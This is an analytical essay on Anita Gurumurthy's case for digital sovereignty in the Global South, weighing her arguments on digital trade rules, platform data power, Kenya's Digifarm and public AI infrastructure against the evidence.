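# Anita Gurumurthy's case for digital sovereignty and policy space in the Global South

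## Gurumurthy's work and the trade rules she opposes

Anita Gurumurthy is a founding member and executive director of IT for Change, a research and advocacy organisation in Bengaluru, India. She leads its work on data and AI governance, feminist approaches to digital justice, and the regulation of platforms, the company-run digital systems that connect buyers, sellers, workers and others and collect data on their dealings. According to IT for Change, she has also served on the UN Secretary-General's ten-member group on technology facilitation and on the high-level committee of NetMundial+10, an internet governance meeting led by Brazil. She co-writes much of her work with her colleague Nandini Chami.

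Her subject is the place of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, taken as a political grouping) in an economy that runs on data. She argues that these countries will stay in low-value roles unless they can set their own rules for data, cloud computing and AI. Two concepts are central to her argument. Policy space is a government's practical and legal freedom to choose economic and regulatory policies. A treaty can reduce it by forbidding a measure, and so can a lack of money, if the government can't afford a measure it is legally allowed to take. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a people, community or state to decide how to govern the digital systems and data it depends on. A government could have plenty of legal policy space but little digital sovereignty, for instance if all its hospitals ran on a foreign company's cloud and nobody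 in the country could replace it.

Many trade agreements now go beyond tariffs and quotas to include digital chapters, which limit what a government may ask of a software company or where it may require data to stay. Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026), in *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, point out that these rules are backed by trade sanctions and can't be changed without the consent of every signatory. Gurumurthy spends so much effort on these little-known clauses because a new parliament can't repeal them on its own, as it could a domestic law.

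### The five proposals

IT for Change's *Why the Dominant Digital Trade Paradigm Will Not Work for Women* is the most compact statement of what Gurumurthy opposes. It sets out five proposals for a global e-commerce regime and argues against each. The paper is unsigned and undated, but its passage on Amazon's seller rankings closely matches one in Gurumurthy and Chami's *From ill-founded delusions to real possibilities* (2019), so it seems fair to read it as close to her own position. Both papers respond to the claim that open digital trade will empower women, which explains their choice of examples.

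A government that agreed to lower import duties on goods bought online could no longer tax foreign parcels above the agreed level, whether to raise money or to protect a local manufacturer. Raising the "de minimis" threshold, the value below which a parcel enters duty-free, would also limit its power to tax. IT for Change argues that most developing countries are net importers in online trade, so they would lose revenue, cut welfare budgets and push care work back onto women. The revenue loss is plausible, but the other effects depend on governments failing to replace the money and then cutting care in particular, and the paper treats both as nearly automatic.

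**A permanent ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions.** In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) declared that they would continue not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions", and they renewed this moratorium roughly every two years. They never defined the phrase. Jose (2026) explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that some developing countries read it as covering only the signal, which would leave them free to tax the film or software that the signal carries. A mixed group of richer and poorer members read it as covering the content too. On that broad reading, a permanent ban would stop a government from ever charging duty on a downloaded game, and possibly on cloud hosting. It would also strengthen the commitment, since the moratorium was soft law and no member could bring a WTO case over a breach of it alone.

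Many developing countries have promised little market opening for services that foreign firms supply across the border. Jose reports that some of them also fear that other members would use a broad tariff ban to argue that these countries had opened those markets.

**A ban on compulsory disclosure of source code and algorithms** would stop a government from making a foreign company show how its software produces rankings, sets prices or selects people. IT for Change's main example is Amazon's "Buy Box", the panel that names a default seller for each product. It says 82% of sales go through that panel, and argues that the known criteria for choosing the seller (free shipping, high stock levels, quick replies to customers) work against small firms run by women. It also cites research on domestic-work platforms that match workers to households by marital status, religion or caste.

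Gurumurthy opposes **wider market access and "national treatment" for foreign digital firms**. National treatment means treating a foreign supplier no worse than a domestic one. Together the two commitments would stop a government from reserving part of a market for local companies, or from admitting foreign platforms only if they set up a local office. Gurumurthy and Chami give an example from farming. In 2019, sixteen Asia-Pacific states were negotiating a trade pact, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership. Proposals in those talks would have waived local sourcing conditions and let e-commerce companies own farmland for service-related purposes. IT for Change also objects on legal grounds that governments made their existing WTO services commitments before platforms existed, and that powerful countries now want those commitments to apply whatever the technology.

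A rule guaranteeing **unrestricted cross-border data flows** would prohibit data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country where it was collected. Rangel and colleagues quote two such articles from the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA). One forbids the parties to "prohibit or restrict" transfers of information across borders for a covered company's business, and the other forbids them to make local servers a condition of doing business. Under those articles, a health ministry could order a foreign records company to keep patient files in the country only if the order fell within an exception. Rangel and colleagues judge the USMCA's exceptions the weakest of the three treaty models they compare.

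IT for Change wants localisation for a different reason, so that governments can build public data sets from the data private platforms hold. Courts can more easily reach a server inside the country, but its location gives the state no right to the data on it. A government would still need a separate law on access, and it could pass one without requiring local storage, though enforcing it abroad would be harder.

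### A regulator and a lender's algorithm

How much a source-code clause limits a government depends on the clause's exceptions. Suppose a foreign company lends money through a phone app, and women with good repayment records complain that it keeps refusing them. The country's financial regulator wants to see the scoring algorithm, and the country has signed a treaty with a source-code clause copied from Article 19.16 of the USMCA.

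The clause bars governments from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. So the regulator can't require every foreign lender to hand over its scoring model before opening for business. But the clause lets a regulator or court demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, provided there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The complaints give the regulator grounds for such an investigation, so it can get the code. It probably can't publish the code, though, and it would need confidentiality terms before showing it to outside auditors.

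It could also submit pairs of test applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, without examining the code. The clause does not prevent this. If the model learned its scoring from past loans, such tests may well show more than the code would, since the code alone reveals little about what the model learned.

The regulator would have a weaker case for inspecting all lenders routinely. It could argue that a routine check is still an "inspection", or rely on the treaty's general exceptions or on the latitude that trade agreements usually give financial regulators to protect depositors and the stability of the financial system. Each of these has conditions, and the last does not obviously cover discrimination against borrowers.

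IT for Change writes that governments which accept such clauses are "essentially giving up their right to regulate against unfair discrimination". That is too strong for a clause with the USMCA's exceptions, under which the regulator loses the power to examine the algorithm before anyone has complained. This is still a serious loss, because a rejected applicant rarely knows why the algorithm rejected her and so has little basis for a complaint.

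### The case for the rules, and her reply

Supporters of open digital trade also make a development argument. Jose summarises modelling which finds that duties on electronic transmissions would raise little money and would probably cost the economy more than they raised. The duties would fall on local consumers and on local businesses that buy foreign software, including those in traditional sectors. A consumption tax that treats foreign and domestic suppliers alike would raise revenue more efficiently. Protection may work only for countries with home or regional markets big enough to sustain the protected firms, which leaves out much of the Global South.

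A weaver who can reach foreign buyers through a website needs no export agent, and international agencies have built programmes on that hope. The International Trade Centre, a joint UN–WTO agency, planned to connect three million women entrepreneurs to the market by 2021. Fixed rules should also protect small exporters from officials who introduce new charges or categories without warning. Businesses outside Silicon Valley want such rules too. eTrade for all's *WTO members discuss duty-free electronic transmissions, hear views from private sector* records business representatives from Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, as well as Europe, asking a WTO workshop to keep the moratorium.

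In *Making digital trade policy work for women's rights and gender equality* (2018), her slides for the WTO's 2018 Public Forum, Gurumurthy described the dominant approach as "big bang" liberalisation. She gave the WTO a fuller reply a year later with Chami, arguing that a small firm that goes online enters a marketplace owned by a platform, on the platform's terms. They cite an International Trade Centre survey of 2,200 small and medium-sized firms in 11 developing countries, in which membership fees and sales commissions, some as high as 40%, were the biggest obstacle to taking part. They also describe women running homestays in Indonesia, who can stay independent and get few guests, or join TripAdvisor and put up with discounts announced without warning.

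This is good evidence that market access is worth less than its promoters say. It doesn't show that the firms would do better without the platforms, and a tariff on downloads would do nothing about a 40% commission. Several remedies that Gurumurthy and Chami propose, such as stronger competition law and labour protection for platform workers, are domestic laws that the five proposals would still largely allow. Their case against the trade rules is strongest where the rules block regulators from getting something they need, above all code and data.

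The charge of double standards is also well supported. IT for Change accuses powerful governments of pursuing their own digital industrialisation (building a country's own capacity to reorganise its economic sectors around data) while telling poorer ones to keep their markets open. Rangel and colleagues list American measures that are hard to reconcile with free data flows, including a rule in force since 2015 that keeps defence-related government data on servers in US territory. They also report that recent US agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia require those two countries, but not the United States, to let data flow freely.

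### The Global Digital Compact

In 2024, Gurumurthy and Chami applied the same argument to the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding framework for international cooperation on digital technology that governments were negotiating at the United Nations. Writing on the website Bot Populi, they criticised the fourth revision of the draft for relying on private investment for digital infrastructure, and for a view of human rights that left out workers and the environment in AI supply chains. They also thought its open-door consultations would favour large technology companies, and called for a binding "global digital constitutionalism" instead.

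The objection most relevant to policy space concerned data. The draft promoted "interoperable" data governance so that data could "flow with trust" between countries. Interoperability began as an engineering term for systems that can exchange files. Gurumurthy and Chami accept common file formats, but they object that the draft extended the term to data rules themselves, so that countries with different views on privacy, public benefit and commercial use would converge on one model. They wanted the Compact to recognise instead each state's "strategic autonomy" to decide how data crosses its borders.

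The General Assembly adopted the Compact in September 2024 without taking that course. The final text lists interoperable data governance among its five objectives and still refers to data flows "with trust". The Compact calls for the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance, but so did the draft. The criticism on data therefore applies about as well to the adopted text as to the draft. The stakes are lower than in a trade treaty, though, because no government can face sanctions for ignoring the Compact.

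### Where the rules stand

The tariff moratorium has lapsed. WTO ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, and the conference chair's official summary, reproduced in *MC14 Reactions* (2026), confirms that they ran out of time to extend it. The moratorium was set to end with the conference or on 31 March, whichever came first. The talks broke up early on 30 March, so it probably lapsed that day and not on 31 March, the date usually given.

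The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension of the moratorium to the end of 2030. Jose gives a less one-sided account, in which Brazil and Turkey wanted the customary two years and the United States held out for nearly five. Countries in the Global South did not all support Gurumurthy's position. India and South Africa had wanted the moratorium to expire, though they softened their stance at the conference, while the African, Caribbean and Pacific group had proposed renewing it until the next conference.

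Some WTO members have since moved to restore the commitment among themselves. A coalition that numbered 23 members in May has promised not to charge such duties on one another. A separate group of 67, about 40% of the membership, is bringing its own Agreement on Electronic Commerce into effect. The agreement bans the duties among its parties, on the broad reading and with no end date. But it is much narrower than the regime IT for Change attacked. Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce* notes that negotiators dropped market access in 2022, and the text they settled in 2024 also left out free data flows and source code.

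The agreement's legal standing is in dispute. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long argument in July over whether the group may use WTO staff and institutions when the full membership has not accepted the agreement. The argument continued in October, when the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to act as the agreement's depositary and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The October meeting also ended without a decision on the moratorium, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

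Governments outside these deals have formally regained the policy space that Gurumurthy wanted them to keep. Jose doubts that many will use it soon, because customs officers have no settled way to value a download or determine when it entered the country. Bilateral pressure may also take that space away before they use it. Jose cites an analysis of US deals with nine trading partners, which found that Washington sought digital commitments by threatening higher tariffs on other trade. Several of the deals include a permanent ban on duties on electronic transmissions. Indonesia is the only WTO member known to have created tariff lines for downloaded goods. It had set the rate at zero and has now promised the United States that it will delete those lines.

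## How control of data produces dependency

Gurumurthy's opposition to the trade rules rests on a theory about what companies do with data once they have it. In *The Intelligent Corporation*, Gurumurthy and Chami (2020) argue that a platform's records are the main source of its power, and that countries whose people supply the records come to depend on the companies that hold them. If they are right, a government that can't inspect these records or keep them in the country loses far more than it would if they were only a by-product of the platform's business. The essay, written for the Transnational Institute's annual series on corporate power, is polemical in tone, but its causal argument is specific enough to check.

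### How a platform comes to run its market

Uber's ride-hailing software, for example, records every trip, and the company uses the records to learn which routes are quickest and where passengers will be waiting. Taxi drivers used to earn money from knowing the neighbourhood, but that knowledge is worth much less once software gives it to everyone. Gurumurthy and Chami call the company's advantage an "intelligence premium", by analogy with the premium that the first firm to market an invention used to earn. This advantage attracts more passengers and drivers, whose trips supply more records, and the company makes it hard for them to leave.

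Eventually the company starts selling in the market it runs. The essay cites reports that Uber and its Indian rival Ola favoured cabs they owned or leased over those of other drivers. Its other main example is Amazon, which used marketplace data to launch own-brand versions of popular products and undercut independent sellers. Lina Khan, a US competition scholar, uses the term "appropriation" for the risk that a platform's owner can see what dependent businesses are selling well and copy it.

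This last step is believable but not unique to platforms, since supermarkets have long used till records to decide which own-label goods to put beside their suppliers' brands. The claim that the premium is what draws people in is weaker, because money can also draw them in. Gurumurthy and Chami themselves write that platforms win by forgoing profits and buying up rivals. They quote a journalist's estimate that seven start-ups, including Uber, Lyft and WeWork, would together lose nearly $14 billion in one year. Those companies had plenty of data and still needed investors to cover their losses. A law that gave a local ride-hailing firm access to Uber's trip records would not give it investors as willing to wait for profits.

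### Metcalfe's law

The essay also invokes Metcalfe's law, which bases a network's value on the number of possible connections between its members. A network of n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so 10 members have 45 and 100 members have 4,950. A rival with a tenth of the members would therefore have less than 1% of the value, and a small Kenyan or Indonesian platform would have no hope of competing.

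Possible connections are a poor measure of a network's value because people never use most of them. A passenger in Nairobi gains nothing from a driver in Jakarta. A marketplace with 90 buyers and 10 sellers has 4,950 possible pairs of members, but only 900 of them match a buyer with a seller, and an eleventh seller may hurt the other ten. Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly proposed in 2006 that value grows more like n log n, since a member's most useful contacts matter far more than the rest. On their formula, going from 10 members to 100 multiplies the value by 20, compared with 110 under Metcalfe's law. The larger network is then worth twice as much per member, an advantage that a good local rival might overcome.

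Gurumurthy and Chami mention Metcalfe's law only briefly, and most of their argument depends on learning from data. But they don't consider that learning may also have diminishing returns. A lender probably learns a lot from its first ten thousand loans and less from the next ten thousand. If so, a latecomer needs only enough data to make decent predictions, not as much as the leader has.

### From companies to countries

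The essay extends its argument from firms to countries, claiming that territories that supply data to US and Chinese platforms are "locked into the low-value parts of the new economic order", just as empires impoverished their colonies. Gurumurthy, Chami and colleagues (2020) explain the reasoning in *Unskewing the Data Value Chain*. They draw on work by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, to argue that value gathers at the two ends of production, with research, data and innovation at one end and knowledge of the market at the other. Manufacturing and routine services in the middle earn much less. If foreign companies hold both ends, a country's firms and workers are left competing for the middle. The paper predicts a "tiered digital economy", in which a few countries capture most of the gains, others do the low-value work, and the rest only buy the services.

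Countries can struggle to advance by developing their own platforms, because a local platform may make no profit until it reaches a critical mass of users, and a successful one attracts buyers. Third World Network's summary of UNCTAD's findings notes that Walmart bought India's Flipkart, Alibaba bought Lazada in South-East Asia, and Amazon bought Souq in the Middle East. Gurumurthy and colleagues add that multinationals fund research centres in developing countries and then hold the resulting patents abroad. Regulators can also overlook the data included in a takeover. When the Singaporean company Grab took over Uber's Indonesian business, the competition authorities did not assess the data that came with it.

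*The Intelligent Corporation*'s most direct evidence that data can give a company power over a state comes from South Africa. In 2012 the country's social security agency hired a payments company to distribute welfare grants. The company used its access to recipients' bank details to make unauthorised deductions for loans and other products from its sister firms. It also threatened to take the entire database if the government ended the contract, which made the company very hard to punish. This dependency came from a badly designed contract rather than a platform's growth. The government would have been much harder to threaten if it had kept its own working copy of the records.

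The Kenya that Cerri and Mexi describe in *Digital Dividends or Dependency* looks much like the middle tier. About 1.9 million Kenyans did digital work by 2025, about 1.2 million of them through platforms. Foreign companies own most of those platforms and store and monetise most of the data abroad. Cerri and Mexi call the result "industrial thinness", meaning that the economy has many digital services but little control over the systems that organise them.

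Their account fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that losing data caused Kenya's position. Kenya also has less capital and a smaller home market than the United States, and it might well do low-value work even if all its data stayed in the country. Europe fits the theory less well. ITWeb Africa's *Africa still trailing in quest for digital economies* gives Europe only 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, yet Europe isn't confined to low-value work. A lack of big platforms therefore can't be enough to keep a country poor. It probably does most harm in countries with few other strong industries.

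### What became of Digifarm

Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecoms company, was still piloting Digifarm when Gurumurthy and Chami wrote about it. According to gui2de, a research group at Georgetown University, the original package offered small farmers discounted supplies, lessons by phone, and Safaricom's own financial services, including its mobile money system, M-PESA. Gurumurthy and Chami saw Digifarm as an attempt "to enclose valuable data" about farming practices and credit behaviour, so that Safaricom could build financial services around M-PESA.

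They were largely right about the business model. A farmer joins DigiFarm by dialling a short code and entering an ID number and the farm's location, size and crops. According to Safaricom's *DigiFarm General*, the company uses this profile and a credit score to decide on loans, and shares data with its lending partners. It can also recover a loan from the buyer or cooperative that takes the farmer's produce, according to Safaricom's *DigiFarm FAQs*. Onyeagoro (2026) reports in *Safaricom’s Digifarm Platform Aims to Connnect Farmers to Markets and Services* that sales records from Digifarm's marketplace help farmers qualify for credit, while banks and agribusinesses get data and direct access to millions of farmers.

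The terms can be hard on farmers. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *App-solutely Plowing Through*, the Kenyan journalist Zahra Moloo objects that Digifarm gets farm data for free and creates demand for seeds from Syngenta, a multinational agribusiness. She also cites GRAIN, an organisation that supports small farmers, which found that late payers owed a penalty of 15% of the outstanding balance. Farmers who defaulted went on a blacklist that cut them off from other lenders too, so data collected to help farmers get credit can also be used to deny it.

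But the self-reinforcing growth described in the theory has not followed. CGIAR's *Digital Food Systems Evidence Clearing House* recorded 1,038,817 registered farmers, of whom only 30% were active. Safaricom (2023) reported 1.6 million registered farmers for the 2022 financial year, and loans of KSh 940 million to 167,000 of them. Three years later, lending had hardly changed, even before allowing for inflation. HapaKenya's *Safaricom contributed Ksh 809 billion to the GDP in FY 2025* (2025) reported a total of KSh 945 million across 169,000 loans, an average of about KSh 5,600, or roughly €37 at mid-2026 exchange rates.

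Safaricom explained that many farmers needed help in person to use even simple phone menus, and that products had to vary by crop, season and region. Digifarm therefore needed the intricate local knowledge that *The Intelligent Corporation* says farming platforms make irrelevant.

The service has survived, and in November 2025 it began offering tea farmers cash ahead of their factory payments, as Capital Business' *Digifarm Launches Jipange Cash Advance to Empower Smallholder Tea Farmers* (2025) reports. It isn't clear that this kind of business is profitable. allAfrica's *Agrifin Summit to Tackle Survival of Digital Farming Services Beyond Donor Funding* (2026) previewed an October meeting in Nairobi on how digital farming services in general could survive after development funding ran out.

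Control of the company has changed more than the lending has. Vodacom's *Update on the Acquisition of a Further 20% Interest in Safaricom PLC* (2026) announced that the South African group completed the purchase on 30 June, buying 15 of the 20 percentage points from the Kenyan government. Vodacom now holds 55%, which, according to its British parent, Vodafone, gives both companies controlling ownership. Kenya's High Court had suspended the sale in May over concerns about the constitution and data sovereignty, as Daily Investor (2026) reports, but the Court of Appeal lifted the order on 26 June.

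Safaricom wholly owns Digifarm, so the sale put Kenyan farmers' records under a foreign group's majority control. Data localisation would not have prevented this, because the records could stay on a server in Nairobi while the company that held them changed owners. The group gained control by buying the government's shares for KSh 204 billion, so no platform had to outcompete anyone.

### The colonial comparison

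Gurumurthy and Chami open their essay with the East India Company. Marx used the term "primitive accumulation" for the seizure of land and other resources that supplied capitalism's initial wealth, and they see platforms doing something similar with the records of everyday life, which they call "data dispossession". They say "data extractivism" becomes normal once people can enter a market only on a platform owner's terms, and they describe the whole as a "neo-colonial project".

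The essay doesn't use the terms "digital colonialism" or "data colonialism". The second term comes from the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who argue in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that companies now appropriate human life as a raw material, in rich countries as well as poor ones. Gurumurthy and Chami share some of that concern, but pay more attention to which countries gain and which lose.

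They also count Chinese companies among the colonisers. Their examples are Facebook, which offered subsidised internet access to reach new data markets, and Alibaba, which trained small African firms in online trade to learn about markets it didn't know. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, points out that this differs from the old North–South divide, since China, one of the two dominant countries, is a developing country in UN terms. This makes the colonial comparison less exact but doesn't weaken the economic argument, because the theory predicts gains for whichever country holds the data, whatever its history.

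"Enclose", the word Gurumurthy and Chami chose for Digifarm, is more accurate than "dispossession" because data can be copied. A farmer who tells Digifarm what she grows still knows it afterwards, whereas she couldn't plant land she had lost. She doesn't have the combined record of a million farms, but she never had it. The complaint that still holds is that the company keeps this record to itself, although others could use it without wearing it out.

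People also get services in return for their data. CGIAR reports that farmers repaid nearly 90% of almost 60,000 early Digifarm loans and that a growing number borrowed again, which suggests that many found the loans worthwhile. Gurumurthy and Chami could reply that an exchange isn't voluntary if the platform is the only way into the market, but this reply is weak for Digifarm because most registered farmers weren't using the platform. Still, their claim about countries doesn't depend on users being cheated, since the profits and skilled jobs could go abroad even if every borrower were better off.

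Colonial rule also involved conquest, slavery and famine, and a farming app does nothing comparable. Couldry and Mejias accept this difference, and compare the two by what they achieve, taking resources on a huge scale, rather than by their violence. Gurumurthy's economic argument can concede the same point without weakening much. The political difference is a harder problem for her, because a colony could not pass laws against the East India Company, whereas Kenya's parliament can regulate Safaricom, and Kenya's government chose to sell its shares. Talk of colonisers can hide how much a government has decided for itself. Trade treaties that remove those choices, some of them backed by tariff threats, support her case better than the colonial analogy does.

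### Checking the figures

The essay's best-known statistic is accurate. UNCTAD's 2019 report put the US and Chinese share of the market value of the 70 largest digital platforms at as much as 90%. Africa and Latin America together had 1%. ITWeb Africa gives the total as more than $7 trillion in 2017, which makes their share about $70 billion. UNCTAD's 2021 edition still put the US and Chinese share at almost 90%.

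Market value is a limited measure of who benefits. It reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and it assigns all of that value to the country where the company has its head office. At the time, the South African company Naspers owned almost a third of Tencent, one of China's largest platforms. The statistic is good evidence of where the big platforms are, but it does little to explain why they are there.

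Other numbers in the essay are much weaker. As a sign of growing market power, Gurumurthy and Chami cite UNCTAD figures in which Amazon's ratio of profits to sales rose from 10% in 2005 to 23% in 2015. But Amazon's 2015 accounts show net income of about $600 million on sales of $107 billion, or less than 1%. The 23% must be based on a far broader measure of profit, which Gurumurthy and Chami don't specify.

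The essay's forecast that platform companies would mediate over 30% of global economic activity by 2025 seems to go back to the consultancy McKinsey, which suggested in 2017 that digital "ecosystems" could account for about 30% of global corporate revenue by that year. Those ecosystems were broad groupings of industries, not just platform companies, and the essay has "will" where McKinsey had "could". No agreed measure of "mediated" activity exists, so nobody can say exactly how far off the forecast was. Online retail, among the largest markets that platforms run, came to roughly $6 trillion a year in the mid-2020s, in a world economy of over $100 trillion. The total would approach 30% only if it included things like every payment or sale that a platform touched.

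The essay's job forecasts are weaker. It attributes to the World Bank a prediction that over two-thirds of workers in developing countries are likely to lose their jobs. The Bank's *World Development Report 2016* estimated that two-thirds of jobs there could technically be automated, but added that low wages and slow adoption would soften the effect. The essay also predicts that AI-led disruption of manufacturing will put over 40% of the global workforce out of work within 15 to 25 years. It is too early to test that forecast against events, since the period ends between 2035 and 2045. But manufacturing employs only about one worker in seven worldwide, so even the loss of every factory job would fall far short of 40%.

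Evidence from Kenya gives more support to the essay's less dramatic prediction, that most people would end up in low-paid service work. Cerri and Mexi find that digital work there has grown, but with unstable earnings and little social protection. In Nairobi, employees of the outsourcing company Sama who screened harmful content for global technology firms reported psychological trauma and unpredictable pay.

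## Digital industrialisation and public control of cloud and AI

The industrial policy that Gurumurthy recommends began with her colleague Parminder Jeet Singh. In *Digital Industrialisation in Developing Countries*, Singh (2018) argued that governments should plan for a data-based economy much as they once planned for factories. He wrote the paper for the Commonwealth Secretariat and submitted a draft to an UNCTAD meeting that April.

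### A platform in place of the factory

For Singh, a digital business sells "digital intelligence", the predictions and decisions it draws from data, so a software industry doesn't count as digital industrialisation. A Bengaluru company that sells payroll software to hospitals wouldn't qualify as a digital business, but one that collects records from hospitals, clinics and pharmacies and uses them to direct patients and plan drug supplies would. A country could have thousands of companies like the first and still have a foreign platform reorganise its health system. Gurumurthy and Chami described a similar failure in India when they told Kalia (2026), in *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*, that the growth of Indian software since the 1980s did little to transform the country's core sectors.

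In an industrial economy, the factory organised production around machines. Singh expects sector-wide platforms to take its place, because whoever runs one can reorganise a whole sector, such as farming or transport, around its data. He is concerned about companies that try to own the marketplace for an entire sector, keep its data to themselves, and suppress or co-opt any innovation that threatens them. He does not object to digital companies that offer one narrow service, because they usually face competition.

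The comparison with earlier industrialisation holds for how a sector is organised but not for jobs. The economist Dani Rodrik has pointed out that factories gave stable work to large numbers of people with moderate skills. A platform can reorganise a sector while employing very few people. A country could therefore succeed at digital industrialisation, as Singh defines it, without getting the jobs that made industrialisation so attractive.

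Singh wants governments to build public data infrastructure to stop one company from capturing a sector. Part of it would support everyday digital transactions, and part would make personal data useful without exposing it. The most ambitious part is a set of shared databases for each important sector. In farming, such a database might combine soil tests, weather records and crop prices from many sources, and any start-up could build a service on it. Singh justifies the state's role by arguing that companies collect most of this data from people and places they don't own, so a government can act as trustee of the data, as it does for natural resources.

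He calls this a mixed economy. Private companies would still provide most services, while the state built the data infrastructure, regulated the sector monopolies and ran public platforms in a few key areas. He contrasts it with the American model, in which big companies lead, and with China's state-directed capitalism. He argues that developing countries never industrialised without a large public sector and shouldn't expect to industrialise digitally without one. But he also describes the United States and China as the only two successful digital economies so far. The model he recommends was just beginning to appear in India and the EU, so he couldn't point to a country where it had succeeded.

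Singh was happy to leave ordinary software to a single global market because companies develop it for rich countries and can supply poorer ones at little extra cost. He thought data, by contrast, was most valuable when it was local. Large AI models don't fit this distinction well, since a company trains a chatbot once, on text from all over the world, and can offer it almost anywhere, much like software. On Singh's 2018 reasoning, a developing country might buy access, but Gurumurthy's later work gives reasons for not relying on that.

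### Why she doubts technology transfer

One of these reasons appears in *The Digital Inflection Point*, an IT for Change paper by Gurumurthy and Korjan on technology and international development. The paper is undated, but its newest links are from April 2023. A carmaker that licensed its machinery to a local firm left behind knowledge the firm could keep using, but a platform's most valuable knowledge comes from data that keeps flowing to its owner, so a one-off copy of its software would soon be out of date. Gurumurthy and Korjan conclude that technology transfer has become "somewhat peripheral", and that aid for digital inclusion may just sign up new users for foreign platforms.

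They also cite the development scholars Ha-Joon Chang and Calestous Juma, who found that technology transfer worked mainly for countries with strong economies, which could demand technology in return for market access. This is persuasive, but it makes the digital case look less new, because poor countries with little bargaining power also struggled to obtain manufacturing technology.

Open-weight AI models are a partial exception to the argument. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without sending data back to them. The best of these models, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed ones. A ministry that downloads one gets a lot of technology for free, but doesn't gain the ability to train its successor. Gurumurthy and Korjan would say that countries most need this ability, and they endorse UNCTAD's advice that technology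 should come with the capacity to innovate.

They were too quick to treat the platform business as unsettled. They wrote that Uber and Airbnb had no clear route to profitability, but Airbnb had already reported a profit for 2022, and Uber made an operating profit in 2023.

### Data and trade secrets

Gurumurthy, Chami and Sharma (2023), in *Digital Transformation for Development*, turned the general idea into a programme for the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states. On data, they worried that large companies gain most from what the state provides for free. India's Unified Payments Interface is a public system that lets any bank or payment app move money. By 2023, private apps such as Google Pay and Paytm carried over 80% of its transactions without paying to use it, while the public app, BHIM, had a much smaller share. Walmart owned most of PhonePe, the largest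 private app.

They therefore want a "no free-riding" rule in the UN-backed standard for digital public goods, which covers open software, data and AI models. Commercial users would have to accept conditions, such as contributing something in return. Such conditions would be hard to apply to open-source software, because its standard licences can't forbid commercial use or charge royalties for it. Some licences do require anyone who distributes an improved version to publish the improvements, which would partly achieve the aim. Free access probably also helped the payments system spread, and small Indian firms, not just Google, could use it.

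The programme proposes that data pooled between countries come with terms like those of the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources. A company that used a global pool of farm data might have to license the resulting products to others and add data of its own. The programme's example is Regeneron, a US company that used Ebola gene sequences from an open gene bank to develop and patent a drug. The virus sample came from Guinea, which had not given permission and had no way to claim a share of the benefits, and this was a real gap in the rules. But the programme goes too far in saying that Regeneron contributed nothing to society in return, since the drug reduced deaths in a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

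Data that companies collect themselves is harder to reach. In 2024, IT for Change and Data Privacy Brasil, a Brazilian research organisation, wrote a policy brief on this for the T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20. The brief, which IT for Change (2024) lists under Mariana Rielli's name, draws on earlier papers by Gurumurthy and Chami.

The T20 Brasil brief sets out three conditions for a trade secret. The information must not be readily available to experts in the field, its secrecy must have commercial value, and the holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Unlike a patent, a trade secret can last indefinitely. Suppose a developer in Lagos needs several years of trip records to plan bus routes. A ride-hailing company can refuse to share its records, and by the time the developer has collected its own, the company will have several more years' worth. The brief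 calls the result a "tragedy of the anticommons", in which people underuse a resource because too many owners can shut others out.

Secrecy can also stop people from challenging a decision. The brief cites Eric Loomis, an American defendant who could not find out how a commercial algorithm had rated his risk of reoffending. It says he was imprisoned for six years because of that rating, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because the judge had other grounds for it. The complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on whether the rating determined his sentence.

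The brief calls on the G20 to start work on a UN framework for data, with different sharing duties for states and companies. Under its proposals, courts and parliaments would stop trade-secret law from expanding to cover aggregate and non-personal data (data that does not identify a person), and competition authorities would investigate whether dominant companies use secrecy to keep rivals out. The brief also expresses hope that governments will renegotiate trade rules that ban source-code disclosure. It predicts that technology companies will resist and may leave some countries, but argues that other firms could replace them if public policy supported innovation.

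Narrowing trade-secret law alone would not give the Lagos developer anything. The brief says it is already accepted that raw data has no trade-secret protection, yet companies still keep it because nobody else has a right to demand it. The sharing duties are therefore essential to the proposal, and the legal reform mainly removes an excuse for ignoring them. The brief's success story supports this reading. Uber at first refused to share trip data with the Lagos government, then agreed without any change to trade-secret law. But the data went to a regulator, and a local developer would need a further right to use it.

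### Shared computing and small models

A developer with good data still needs computers to process it. The 2023 programme asked for aid earmarked for public platforms, data and AI infrastructure, and for a stronger role for the UN Technology Bank, which helps the least developed countries with science and technology. Gurumurthy has since pursued the idea largely through the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups. APC and IT for Change convened the Forum's strategy meeting in Johannesburg in February 2025. Gurumurthy is the contact for the Forum's October 2025 comments on a UN review of digital policy.

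In those comments, *Zero draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025), the Global Digital Justice Forum asks governments to build shared cloud and data infrastructure as a "CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. The Forum also wants an international taskforce to find ways to make the digital corporations that have gained most contribute funding for infrastructure in developing countries. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Forum's submission dated 7 May, describes the facility as a network of research centres with a central hub. The Forum argues that public money is necessary because private investors avoid projects with high risks and low returns.

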